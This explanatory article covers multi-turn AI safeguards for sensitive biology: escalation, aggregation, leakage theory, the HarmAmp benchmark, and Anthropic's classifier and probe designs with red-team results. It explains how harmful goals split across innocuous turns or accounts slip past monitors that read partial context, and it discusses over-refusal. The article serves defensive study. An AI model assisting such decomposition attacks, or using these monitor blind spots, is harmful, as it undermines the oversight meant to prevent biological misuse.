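# Detecting escalation and combined intent in multi-turn AI conversations about sensitive biology

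## What are multi-turn safeguards for biology looking for?

Companies that offer AI chat models to the public limit how much those models help with certain parts of biology, because the knowledge behind a vaccine can also help someone who wants to start an outbreak. The limits depend on safeguards, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines as technical measures that developers use to stop users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. Outright requests for forbidden help are fairly simple to handle. It is harder to handle a series of questions that are each acceptable alone, but whose answers together provide help the model would have refused if asked for it all at once. Multi-turn safeguards address this by judging a request in light of the requests and replies that came before it.

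The problem also arises outside biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, warns in its discussion of cyberattacks that a user can "combine individually permissible steps" into a harmful whole. For its tests on violence and self-harm, OpenAI built conversations in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, but the whole conversation may.

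### What the model receives

A turn is one message from the user together with the model's reply. A conversation, or session, is a sequence of turns in which the model can see what came before. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that the model receives the whole history of the conversation with each new message. When a user asks a tenth question, the model also receives the previous nine questions and answers, rather than remembering them as a person would.

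A model can refer to only a limited amount of text while it writes a reply. This limit, called the context window, includes the reply itself and is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of Anthropic's current models have windows of one million tokens, enough for several novels, so an ordinary chat about biology fits easily, but a very long one may not. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software can summarise the early turns or drop the oldest ones. Anthropic notes that a model's accuracy and recall decline as the text grows, even when everything still fits. An early question in a very long session may therefore reach the model in shortened form or carry less weight than it should.

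An account is the registration under which a person or company uses the service. It can hold any number of conversations and may cover more than one person. For example, a business that builds an app on a developer's model may have thousands of users under one account.

### Why developers restrict some biology

Biologists and governments worried about misuse long before chat models existed, and they call the problem "dual-use". The World Health Organization's *Towards a global guidance framework for the responsible use of life sciences* (2022) applies the term to findings, techniques and knowledge from peaceful science that someone could turn to harmful purposes with little or no modification. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two everyday examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the scientists who developed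 captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started from toxic components of snake venom.

Read literally, the definition covers a very large part of biology, so governments have tended to focus their rules on a narrower, more dangerous part of it. In July, for example, the United States Government (2026) adopted a policy that bars federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous in specified ways, requires independent review of projects that might come close, and does not restrict the development of medical countermeasures. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) says that many researchers may not fully recognise when their work has dual-use potential. An innocent user of a chat model can likewise ask about restricted topics without realising it.

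Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for singling out biology: a biological attack could spread far beyond its first target, and laboratory equipment and materials have become cheaper and easier to get, so a lack of know-how is now a larger part of what stops an attacker. A chat model can supply know-how in ways a website cannot, by answering follow-up questions and helping when something goes wrong.

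How much difference this makes in practice is less certain. Anthropic ran trials in which volunteers had up to two days to write a plan for a hypothetical bioweapons acquisition. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of its Claude model without safeguards, and biodefence experts graded the results. The plans written with Claude 4 models scored much higher and contained fewer critical failures, but the trials tested only written plans. An earlier pilot in a real laboratory, using basic procedures, found no sign that Claude helped, though its eight participants were too few to settle the matter. By August 2026 Anthropic had concluded that its newer Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant capabilities unavailable elsewhere. The case for restriction still depends heavily on how bad the worst outcome would be, and Anthropic itself places the danger among low-probability,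 high-impact scenarios.

### Where a safeguard can act

A developer can intervene in the model itself, in a classifier that checks the model's inputs or outputs, in a later review, or at the account level.

Developers train the model itself to decline some requests and answer others only in general terms. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), the company trains its models to give the public high-level explanations of dual-use topics and to withhold the detail a novice would need.

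A classifier is a separate model that scores text, or the main model's internal activity, for a category such as biological weapons content. If the score is high enough, the system can block the reply or, as with Anthropic's Fable 5, hand the request to a less capable model.

Review after the fact means automated systems, and people where necessary, go back over exchanges that looked suspicious. They have more time than a classifier, which must decide while the user waits, but they cannot take back an answer the user has already read.

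Finally, the developer can act against the account by applying stricter filters, withdrawing some capabilities, or suspending or banning the user. For businesses that serve many people, OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes blocking individual end users by their identifiers, although the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations.

"Monitor" is the broader term for any system that watches a conversation or account and can pass, block or flag it. A monitor may contain several classifiers. Products differ considerably in how they arrange these measures and how much of a conversation each one covers.

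### Escalation, aggregation and intent

Three things can each occur without the others in a conversation: the user has a bad aim, the questions move step by step from innocent to dangerous, and the answers together provide real help in doing harm. People often conflate them because the case they fear most contains all three.

Escalation is movement within a conversation from general or harmless requests towards more specific or more dangerous ones. A biology student might ask what a gene is, then how a cell copies its DNA, then how the gene-editing tool CRISPR finds the right spot to cut, and finally why the baker's yeast she edited in class has stopped growing. Each question is more specific than the one before, and the last is a request for practical help with a laboratory problem, but she is only learning. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* mentions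 explaining CRISPR to a high-school pupil and helping a graduate student with a difficult experiment as ordinary good uses of AI, and a student could move from one to the other in an afternoon.

Aggregation is the combining of separately acceptable answers into help that the model would have refused as a single request. For example, suppose a bakery instructs its chat assistant never to give out the recipe for the house loaf. A customer asks which flours the bakery uses, because of an allergy. Later he asks how long the dough rests, then how hot the ovens run, then whether the bread contains any milk, then how much water a dough like that can hold. By the end he has the recipe. This is aggregation without escalation, because the questions move between topics without becoming more sensitive. It also doesn't require ill intent, since he may only want to bake the loaf at home.

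The assistant's replies also matter. If the assistant had answered "a blend of flours" and "overnight, usually", the same questions would have produced no recipe. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) discuss monitors that read only the user's side of a conversation, and point out that the same questions can be safe if the model replies in general terms but harmful if it supplies the working details.

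Intent is what the user means to do with the answers, as distinct from what the answers make possible. Suppose a man tells a chat model that he is going to kill his neighbour's prize marrow, then asks how plants make sugar from sunlight. His intent is clear, but the answer is in school textbooks and doesn't help him harm the plant. The developer might still want to monitor what he asks next.

The distinction matters because escalation, aggregation and intent leave different evidence. Escalation is visible in the order of the messages. To recognise aggregation, a monitor needs some knowledge of the subject, since it must work out what the answers would be enough for when combined. Users sometimes state their intent, but often the conversation contains no sign of it. A monitor that checked only for increasingly specific questions would flag the student and pass the man with the grudge, and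 one that checked only for hostile statements would do the reverse. Both would miss the customer, the only one of the three who obtains something the assistant was supposed to withhold. OpenAI's account rules list "signs of malicious intent" and "a pattern of escalation toward harmful outcomes" as separate grounds for acting against dual-use activity.

### Counting the mistakes

A safeguard's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of benign cases it stops. Over-refusal means refusing or blocking requests that deserved an answer, whether the cause is the model's training or a separate classifier.

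SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, runs a test called BioTIER, which checks whether an AI system refuses harmful biology requests while allowing benign ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards, refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal and allowed 95.3 percent of the benign ones. With 1,000 requests of each kind, those percentages would give the following counts.

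| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 829 | 171 | 1,000 |
| Benign requests | 47 | 953 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is 171 out of 1,000, or 17.1 percent, and the false positive rate is 47 out of 1,000, or 4.7 percent. On the same test, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2 percent of the harmful requests and allowed 99 percent of the benign ones, which is 338 misses and 10 false positives per 1,000 of each. The newer model therefore let through about half as many harmful requests but stopped nearly five times as many benign ones, so either rate alone would give a misleading idea of the change. Both rates can be calculated the same way when each case is a whole conversation.

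Numbers like these should be read with some caution. SecureBio has found that when models don't refuse, their answers vary in how risky they are. BioTIER also counts an answer as a refusal if it doesn't substantively address the question. And SecureBio reports that a model's score can change from one day to the next, which it takes as a sign that developers keep adjusting their safeguards.

Anthropic counts a false positive when a classifier flags content outside the scope the company has set for it. For Fable 5, that scope includes dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so blocking a virologist who is working on a vaccine does not count as a false positive, even though the virologist means no harm. A developer can therefore report a low false positive rate while many legitimate scientists find the model of little use for their work. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable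 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research, and it plans to offer trusted access, which would give verified users capabilities withheld from the general public.

### The same questions from different people

Both rates assume that somebody can tell the harmful cases from the benign ones, which is often difficult in biology. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, observes that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why, so a system that judges requests by content alone will refuse some legitimate users and let some harmful requests through.

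A longer conversation gives a monitor more evidence, and users sometimes reveal their intent, but that evidence may not be enough. Shen and colleagues illustrate their paper with a sequence of innocent-looking turns that could have come from an ordinary user or from an attacker who has spread a harmful goal across them. Evidence from outside the conversation does not always settle the question either. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that the company cut off a group of users without knowing whether they were trying to make a weapon.

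Suppose two people ask a chat model the same questions in the same order and receive the same replies. One is a doctoral student writing a review of how a disease spreads, and the other is planning harm. A monitor that has only the text must treat them alike. It can help both or refuse both, and if it refuses, the student loses at least an afternoon's work.

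## Why can acceptable questions add up to a concerning request?

A bakery customer could learn the recipe for the house loaf by asking only questions that the assistant had no reason to refuse. A supervisor who reviewed each reply separately would find nothing wrong. Restricting what each answer reveals does not limit how much the customer can learn from all of them together. The same is true of any subject, including biology, in which people can combine small answers into a large one.

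### A lock with four digits

Suppose a chat model can output the four-digit code of a bicycle lock, and its developer wants to keep the code from users. Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is what a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when yes and no are equally likely. Identifying one of the 10,000 possible codes takes about 13.3 bits, because 2 to the power of 13.3 is roughly 10,000.

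The developer sets a rule that no answer may reveal more than 4 bits. A user who asks for the whole four-digit code gets a refusal. But each digit has ten possible values, so revealing one gives away only about 3.3 bits, which the rule allows. The user can therefore get the whole code by asking for one digit at a time.

| Question | Bits in this answer | Bits revealed so far | Codes still possible |
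|---|---|---|---|
| First digit? | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1,000 |
| Second digit? | 3.3 | 6.6 | 100 |
| Third digit? | 3.3 | 10.0 | 10 |
| Fourth digit? | 3.3 | 13.3 | 1 |

Tightening the rule only makes the user ask more questions. With a limit of 3 bits per answer, the model would refuse to name a digit, but it could still say whether the first digit is below five, and fourteen well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find any code. A developer who wants to hold the total to 4 bits must also cap the number of questions or keep a record of what the model has already revealed. With such a record, the model could name the first digit and refuse to name the other three.

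### How the argument reached language models

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, applied this reasoning to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chat assistants. They treat a forbidden text as pieces plus a structure that joins them. Each piece can be acceptable, and a user who knows the structure can collect the pieces separately and then join them. A filter that checks only one piece can't detect what the user will combine it with. They note that Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in his fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. In his example, several robots each do something that looks innocent, and their combined actions poison someone.

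Acceptable answers add up to a harmful one only if the person asking knows how to combine them. Letters are the extreme case. Every forbidden text is made of them, and no developer can forbid a model to print them, but they don't help someone reproduce the text because, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, he would already have to know it to put them in the right order. To a lesser degree, the same is true of someone who buys the parts of a grandfather clock one by one. He can build the clock only if he knows how the parts fit together, and in that case he may not have needed much help.

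The danger is therefore greatest when the pieces are hard to get and the structure is easy to work out, or when the user can get the structure from the model too, which Glukhov and colleagues think is possible. They conclude that developers would have to assess the practical risk case by case. They doubt that a better filter will solve the problem, and recommend borrowing from computer security, where engineers control access and monitor what users do.

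### Measuring what an asker can work out

A year later, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) formalized the argument mathematically by distinguishing two kinds of adversary. A "security adversary" tries to make the model produce a particular forbidden output, and either succeeds or fails. An "inferential adversary" wants to learn something and can use any reply that brings her closer to knowing it. A safeguard can therefore block every forbidden output and still let an inferential adversary learn all she needs.

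Their definition starts from impermissible information, meaning a question that a malicious user wants answered, together with the answers that the developer wants to keep from her. Before the conversation she gives the correct answer some probability, and afterwards she gives it another. Glukhov and colleagues define the leakage as:

leakage = probability after × log (probability after ÷ probability before)

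The logarithm measures how much her confidence grew. They multiply it by the final probability because growth alone can mislead. Going from 10 percent confidence to 90 percent and going from 0.1 percent to 0.9 percent are both ninefold increases, but a person at 0.9 percent still has almost no idea.

For a user who starts with no idea of the bicycle lock's code, the formula gives a leakage of 0.003 bits after one digit, 0.07 after two, 1.0 after three and 13.3 after four. Nearly all of the leakage comes with the last digit, because until then she would still have to guess. In a conversation, the last digit corresponds to the closure turn, the first turn whose reply, combined with the earlier ones, would be sufficient for a harmful goal.

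The first digit is harmless to someone who knows nothing else, but it gives a user who already has the other three, perhaps from a friend, the last 3.3 bits needed to open the lock. Glukhov and colleagues therefore require a safeguard to keep leakage under its limit for the worst case in a collection of possible askers who already know different things. Their bound for several answers is the limit for one answer multiplied by the number of answers, plus an allowance for how much the answers depend on one another. With the lock, four answers at 3.3 bits each add up to the entire code.

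Nobody can count bits like this in a real conversation about biology, because there is no list of 10,000 possible answers and no record of what the user already knew. Glukhov and colleagues used multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and found that acceptable answers from one model could raise another model's confidence in the correct choices.

They compare the problem to one that privacy researchers had faced earlier. Organisations used to remove names from data before releasing it, assuming that nobody could then identify the people in it. But a combination of ordinary attributes can be unique to one person, and anyone with a second source that links those attributes to a name can identify that person. Privacy researchers responded with differential privacy, a mathematical framework for adding controlled noise to data or answers so that no single person's record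 changes the result much.

### What a guarantee costs

Glukhov and colleagues borrow from that work for their example of a defence, a model that gives its real answer with a certain probability and otherwise returns an empty reply. The developer sets the probability by dividing the leakage permitted per answer by the most an answer could leak. Suppose the lock's developer wants to limit the leakage from four answers to an average of 4 bits in total, or 1 bit each. An answer could leak at most 3.3 bits, so the model may answer 30 percent of the time.

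The safeguard also makes the model less useful to honest users. Because it cannot identify who is asking, the owner of the lock, who has forgotten his own code, also gets an answer only 30 percent of the time, so the model loses 70 percent of its usefulness to him on that question. If the developer has to allow for forty questions instead of four, the limit falls to 0.1 bits per answer and the model replies only 3 percent of the time.

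Random silence is a crude defence, and it seems unlikely that a company would use it in a product. But Glukhov and colleagues also prove a more general bound, which covers any defence that meets this kind of limit on what an attacker learns. Roughly, an honest user can learn a lot from an answer only if he wants to know something different from what the attacker wants to know, or if the answer makes the attacker more confident of something harmless. An answer about garden birds tells the attacker almost nothing he wants to know, so the limit barely restricts it. But a vaccine maker and an attacker may both want to know how a pathogen grows, and then a tight limit on what the attacker learns is nearly as tight a limit on what the vaccine maker learns.

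The calculation for several answers assumes that the user can ask each question in a fresh conversation, where the safeguard has no history to use. A monitor that reads the whole conversation can allow answers to the early questions and block only the later ones. It can therefore allow many questions that a safeguard without memory would have to refuse because of where they might lead. It loses much of this advantage if someone spreads the requests over several accounts.

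### The mosaic theory

American government lawyers have made a similar argument about documents for decades. The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request federal records, subject to nine exemptions. Agencies sometimes withhold a harmless-looking record on the ground that an enemy could combine it with others, an argument lawyers call the mosaic theory.

In 1980 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, compared pieces of intelligence to pieces of a jigsaw puzzle. Two years later William Webster, then director of the FBI, wrote about a test the bureau had run, called Operation Mosaic. He warned that people could combine harmless records with later releases, or with what they already knew, and so expose the bureau's sources and investigations. Judges recounted this history in a 2019 D.C. Circuit case, *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*. The Supreme Court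 accepted similar reasoning in 1985, when it let the CIA withhold the names of researchers who had worked on one of its programmes.

A court applied the theory to a harder case after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Public interest groups had read reports that detainees were being mistreated, and they asked the Justice Department for the names of everyone it had detained in its investigation, 1,182 people by the government's last tally. A trial judge ordered the department to release the names, but the D.C. Circuit overturned the order by two votes to one. Judge Sentelle (2003) wrote the majority opinion in *Center for National Security Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice*. He accepted that any single name might look trivial, but reasoned that a complete list would show terrorists where the investigation had been looking and which of their members it had missed. He also thought judges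 were badly placed to second-guess counterterrorism officials on this point.

Judge Tatel, who dissented, agreed that the government could probably withhold some of the information, but he objected to treating it all alike. The government had admitted in a declaration that some detainees turned out to know nothing useful, and he asked what terrorists could learn from the names of people they had never heard of. The list might even mislead them. If the government had detained two people in Detroit and questioned a thousand in Chicago, anyone reading the list would wrongly think the investigation centered on Detroit. Officials had also announced several arrests, with names, dates and places. Tatel wanted the government to divide the information into categories and explain under oath how releasing each category would do harm.

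Critics of the mosaic theory tend to accept it as a description. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) calls it uncontroversial as a statement of fact but observes that people usually put it forward as an argument. In the abstract of a 2005 Yale Law Journal note, reprinted by the blog Resource Connection (2005), the legal scholar David Pozen calls the theory "essentially valid" but says agencies have applied it in ways that nobody can falsify and that invite abuse. Any piece of information might be the one somebody lacks, and a person outside the agency cannot prove otherwise.

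An AI developer could fall into the same habit. If any biology question might supply the piece someone is missing, the safest policy is to refuse them all, and no student could show that her question wasn't that piece. The version by Glukhov and colleagues is harder to abuse, at least in principle, because the developer must specify which answer he is protecting and what he assumes the asker already knows. Tatel was asking the Justice Department for something similar. The developer has a reason to stop the next answer if a monitor can identify the harmful whole and the pieces of it that the conversation already contains, but a sensitive topic alone isn't reason enough.

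### What HarmAmp measured

The mathematics shows that answers can add up, but it takes experiments to measure how much help models give over a conversation. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) built a test for this, called HarmAmp, in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*. They took harmful single requests from published collections and had a Claude model screen them. To pass, a request had to call for help beyond what a web search or standard reference provides, lead to something usable, and divide naturally into at least three stages. They rewrote some of the requests that failed, discarded a quarter of the harmful ones, and checked the results by hand.

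The final dataset had 432 malicious scenarios across twelve kinds of risk and 446 benign ones based on questions that only sound sensitive. In 63.7 percent of the scenarios, the model's main contribution was filling gaps in a novice's knowledge or ability.

The comparison used 132 malicious scenarios held out of training. In one condition, the assistant received the whole harmful goal in a single request. In the other, a second model played the user and followed a plan of about four steps, adapting each message to the assistant's previous replies. A classifier then judged whether the assistant had produced a harmful reply.

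| Assistant | Harmful reply to a single request | Harmful reply over a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13 of 132 (9.8%) | 114 of 132 (86.4%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 of 132 (0.8%) | 56 of 132 (42.4%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 132 (0%) | 19 of 132 (14.4%) |

The gap is large, but aggregation is probably not the only cause. A conversation counted only if the classifier recognised a reply as harmful, so a good filter might have caught some of these replies without combining information across turns. A conversation also gives a model more chances to produce a harmful reply than a single request does. Despite the word "amplification", the score counts conversations with a harmful reply and doesn't measure how much more a user could do afterwards.

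It is also unclear how well the result applies to biology, because the figures combine all twelve kinds of risk. The assistants were two small open-weight models and a light version of GPT-5, all well behind the best current systems. Guo and colleagues note that simulated users cannot capture the variety of real attackers, and suggest pairing human participants of different skill levels with models.

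HarmAmp suggests that a monitor can make an assistant much safer with only a small increase in over-refusal. With Llama as the assistant, the most protective ready-made classifier cut the share of harmful conversations from 86 to 30 percent, but over-refusal in benign conversations rose from 9 to 55 percent. Guo and colleagues trained their own monitor to choose among several responses, such as asking about the user's purpose or steering the conversation elsewhere. It cut the harmful share to 10 percent, with over-refusal at 12 percent. Both systems could read the whole conversation, so developers can gain a good deal by using the same history better.

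### Would the combined answers really help?

Combined answers are a concern only if they would help someone who means harm, and there are reasons to doubt that they would. One is that the individual pieces of information are already public. Models learn much of their biology from published text, which a determined reader could find in a library. This is a good objection for some pieces, and refusing to explain standard textbook material frustrates students without preventing harm.

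But a user may not have information that is public. Leakage depends on what the user already knew, and someone who would never have found the right paper learns as much from the model as if the paper had been secret. Confirmation is also valuable. When the groups in the detainee case argued that terrorists must already know which of their members were in custody, Sentelle replied that a complete list could still confirm it. Similarly, a reader with six conflicting accounts of a laboratory method would gain a lot from learning which one works.

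Even when every fact is public, a model can supply structure that someone using a search engine would have to provide himself. If the bakery customer had stayed at home and searched for the recipe, he would have found hundreds of recipes, many of them contradicting one another. A model can ask him what the crust was like and select the two or three worth trying. It can put the steps in order, including the ones that recipe writers leave out because every baker knows them. When he reports that his loaf came out flat, it can suggest that his dough was too warm and tell him what to change.

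The best evidence that a model adds something beyond what a user could find online comes from Anthropic's planning trials, where the comparison group had the internet. HarmAmp is weaker evidence because its screening relied on a judgement about what a web search would provide, and nobody ran the searches. Web search also matters for the formula by Glukhov and colleagues. If the "before" probability is what the user believed before searching the web, the formula also counts information she could have found herself as leakage from the model. It would be fairer to start from what she would believe after an afternoon of competent searching, and the leakage might then be much smaller.

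The hardest objection to answer is that written knowledge is not laboratory skill. Some information is enough on its own, such as the code to a lock, but nobody can keep cells alive just by having read how. The leakage formula measures only the user's confidence in the right answer and leaves out her ability to do the physical work.

A model can narrow this gap by correcting mistakes as they happen, as it did with the flat loaf. A novice who describes what went wrong may get advice that once required an experienced colleague. It is uncertain how far this makes up for missing practice. Anthropic's laboratory pilot was too small, and its model too old, to answer this.

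The objection is also weaker for users who already have laboratory training and lack only a few pieces of knowledge. These users gain the most from a single correct answer, and they also look the most like legitimate researchers.

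## How much of a conversation do deployed safeguards take into account?

A monitor can assess a model's answers in combination only if it receives them, and the safeguards around a model may receive much less of a conversation than the model does. Developers have published a good deal about how these safeguards work, but relatively little about how much of the earlier conversation they process.

### One conversation, several readers

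Suppose a brewery keeps its house yeast alive by a trade-secret method, and a developer has agreed to treat that method like restricted biology. A woman asks a chat model what yeast eats, then how brewers store it between batches. In her third message she mentions two strains, an ordinary baker's yeast and the brewery's own, and asks how long the first keeps in a refrigerator. The model tells her. She types "And the second one?" and the model replies that it lasts about twice as long if she keeps it a few degrees colder.

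The last reply gives away part of the secret. Whether a safeguard has any chance of recognising this depends on what it reads.

| Safeguard | What it reads at the fourth turn | Enough to identify the house yeast? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own training | The whole conversation | Yes |
| Input classifier limited to the newest message | Her last question | No |
| Output classifier | The reply | No |
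| Exchange classifier limited to the newest turn | Her last question and the reply | No |
| Exchange classifier with the full history | The whole conversation | Yes |
| Later review | Whatever the company has stored | Yes, if it stored the third turn |

A "yes" means only that the necessary text is there. The model's response shows that it identified which yeast she meant, and it still answered the question.

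One reason to show a classifier only part of a conversation is to save computation. In a conversation of 100 turns, each 500 tokens long, a classifier that reads only the newest turn reads 50,000 tokens in total, while one that rereads the whole conversation at every turn reads about 2.5 million. Saving earlier calculations avoids much of the repeated work, but a long history still takes up memory and adds to the user's wait.

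Later review can cover several conversations at once. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations, including biological misuse, that its investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people involved used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None of the cases involved the more capable Fable or Mythos models, except one of illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. Stronger safeguards on Fable may have deterred people, but Fable 5 was available for less than three months of that period, and investigators may have missed some misuse.

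### What drops out of view

If the woman keeps chatting about beer for long enough, the software may drop the oldest turns to make room. Once the third turn is gone, the model no longer has the turn that identifies the yeast and probably can't answer "And the second one?", which hinders the user as much as the safeguard. With aggregation, dropping turns hinders only the safeguard. She still has the earlier answers on her screen or in her notes and can name the strain again and carry on, but the model has lost the evidence that she has been collecting the storage method piece by piece.

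A summary keeps more, but the software writes it to help the model continue the task. "The user is comparing how long different yeasts keep" would serve that purpose, but it leaves out the brewery's name, and a monitor that reads the summary instead of the original can't recover it. A developer could give the monitor the original text, if the company still has it, or add a second summary for safety purposes that records which sensitive details the model has already given.

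A new conversation normally contains nothing from earlier ones. If a user returns the next morning with one remaining question, a safeguard that reads only the current conversation cannot connect it to the questions they asked the day before.

Reviewing a conversation after it ends requires stored text, and some services don't store any. OpenAI has had a page called "Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models", according to ConductAtlas (2026), which logs changes to companies' documents. With zero data retention, a classifier can still check a conversation while it is happening, because the text has to pass through the system.

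The newsletter Natural20 reports that Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers to accept 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring. That is ample time to review one chat, but a laboratory project can take much longer. A reviewer in June could not read what the same person asked in March unless the company had already flagged the conversation and kept a copy.

### The classifiers of January 2025

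Anthropic has described its real-time classifiers in some detail, beginning with *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers focused on stopping "universal jailbreaks", ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. They reasoned that an untrained person trying to make a weapon would need detailed answers to many separate questions and couldn't check whether any of them was right, so an occasional lucky answer would be of little use.

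The "constitution" in the title is a written list of permitted kinds of content, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and restricted kinds, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues had a language model write many requests and replies to match the list, and trained two classifiers on them. They also generated long and multi-turn attacks for training.

One classifier reads the model's "entire input", according to Sharma and colleagues. They don't say whether this includes earlier turns, but it may well, since a chat model's input normally does. The other classifier reads only the reply. At each token, it estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off if the estimate gets too high. In the brewery chat, this classifier would have read only a remark about something that lasts twice as long in the cold.

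To test a prototype safeguard, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, including experienced testers, to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. One report initially appeared to be a success because of a fault in the surrounding software, which could send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the text.

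The prototype refused requests far too often to be usable as a product. A later version, trained to block chemical weapons information, stopped more than 95 percent of attacks that its developers had held back from training, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. It raised the computing cost of running the model by 23.7 percent, which is a large expense for one safeguard when a company serves millions of people.

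### Why a reply needs its question

If somebody asks whether a bakery's dough is more than 70 percent water and the model answers "Yes", a classifier that checks only the answer cannot determine what information the model revealed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that people could exploit this general weakness in the earlier design, because the input and the output could each look harmless on their own.

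The team replaced the pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first evaluates the prompt alone, then evaluates the prompt and the reply so far together every few tokens as the model writes. The team did not need a special training method because their existing input classifier worked well enough when they gave it the reply too.

It is less clear how much of a conversation counts as "what prompted it". Cunningham and colleagues write that the classifier assesses each part of a reply in its "full conversational context", which suggests that it reads everything the model reads. They also say it judges outputs in the context of "their corresponding inputs", which would equally fit a classifier that reads only the latest message and its reply. They do not say in the main text how many earlier turns the deployed version receives or what happens when a conversation is too long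 for it. A classifier limited to the latest turn would catch the question about the dough but miss the one about the house yeast.

### A cheap check on everything

The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the pair it replaced, because it used a larger model to read the replies. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute by adding a smaller classifier that checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the larger classifier, which makes the decision. Since a false alarm at the first stage only sends the exchange to the larger classifier, the developer can set the first stage to flag more exchanges without annoying many users.

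The small classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the large one and passed about 10 percent of exchanges on to it. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the small one adds 0.33 units to every exchange and the large one adds an average of 0.10. The small classifier therefore accounts for 77 percent of the total compute, because it checks every exchange. To save much more, the team needed a first stage that used almost no compute.

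As a language model reads and writes, it turns each token into long lists of numbers called activations, which it uses to compute what comes next. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get one score. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe only has to do the multiplying and adding. Cunningham and colleagues compare a probe with a separate classifier, using Google's open-weight Gemma models as an example. A probe on a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier the size of a small Gemma needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

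Probes are also relevant to multi-turn detection because the activations at any point depend on all the text in the model's context window. To reply to "And the second one?", the model has to infer that the woman means the house yeast. A probe might detect this from the activations without processing the earlier turns itself. Whether it does depends on its training, and the paper does not test this case.

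The training method deals with a problem that any monitor of conversations has. A harmful exchange can begin in exactly the same way as a harmless one, but the training label covers the whole exchange. If the probe had to score every token as harmful whenever the exchange ended badly, it would learn to be suspicious of innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's share of the training penalty by how harmful the probe already thinks that point is:

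weight of a token = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all tokens

In an exchange with just three scores, −4, −4 and 3, where higher means more harmful, the weights are about 0.1, 0.1 and 99.8 percent. The probe is therefore barely penalized for scoring the opening as harmless, and nearly all of the training signal comes from the point where the harmful content appears. In a harmless exchange, the same rule concentrates the training signal on any confident false alarm.

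A single odd token can still produce a high score, so during training the probe averages scores over the last 16 tokens. If fifteen of them score −4 and one scores 8, the average is −3.25, which doesn't trigger the probe. In deployment, a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens serves the same purpose and uses less memory.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get forbidden weapons information and whose work was not in the training data. At its best, the probe let about 1.4 percent of the attacks succeed. This nearly matched a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, which needs much more compute, but the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the classifier did. Combining the two worked better than using either alone or combining two ordinary classifiers, because the probe and the classifier tended to make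 different mistakes.

In the production system, the probe scores every exchange as the model writes, and the system calls in the Haiku classifier when that score passes a threshold. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, so a very low classifier score can offset a mildly high probe score. Anthropic ran the system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic throughout December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent of queries.

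### Reading the robustness figures

Throughout the project, people were paid to try to break each version. Cunningham and colleagues counted a way of prompting as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts |
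|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 |

The final version costs about one fortieth as much as the first exchange classifier, so expense is no longer much of a reason for developers to leave traffic unchecked.

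The robustness figures are encouraging but rest on small counts. If the final version had been no better than the oldest, testers would have found between three and four vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none by luck about one time in nine. Combining the last three rows strengthens the case for exchange classifiers, since testers found 8 vulnerabilities in nearly a million attempts. But the payment rules and the questions changed partway through, and the classifiers were not all used on the same model.

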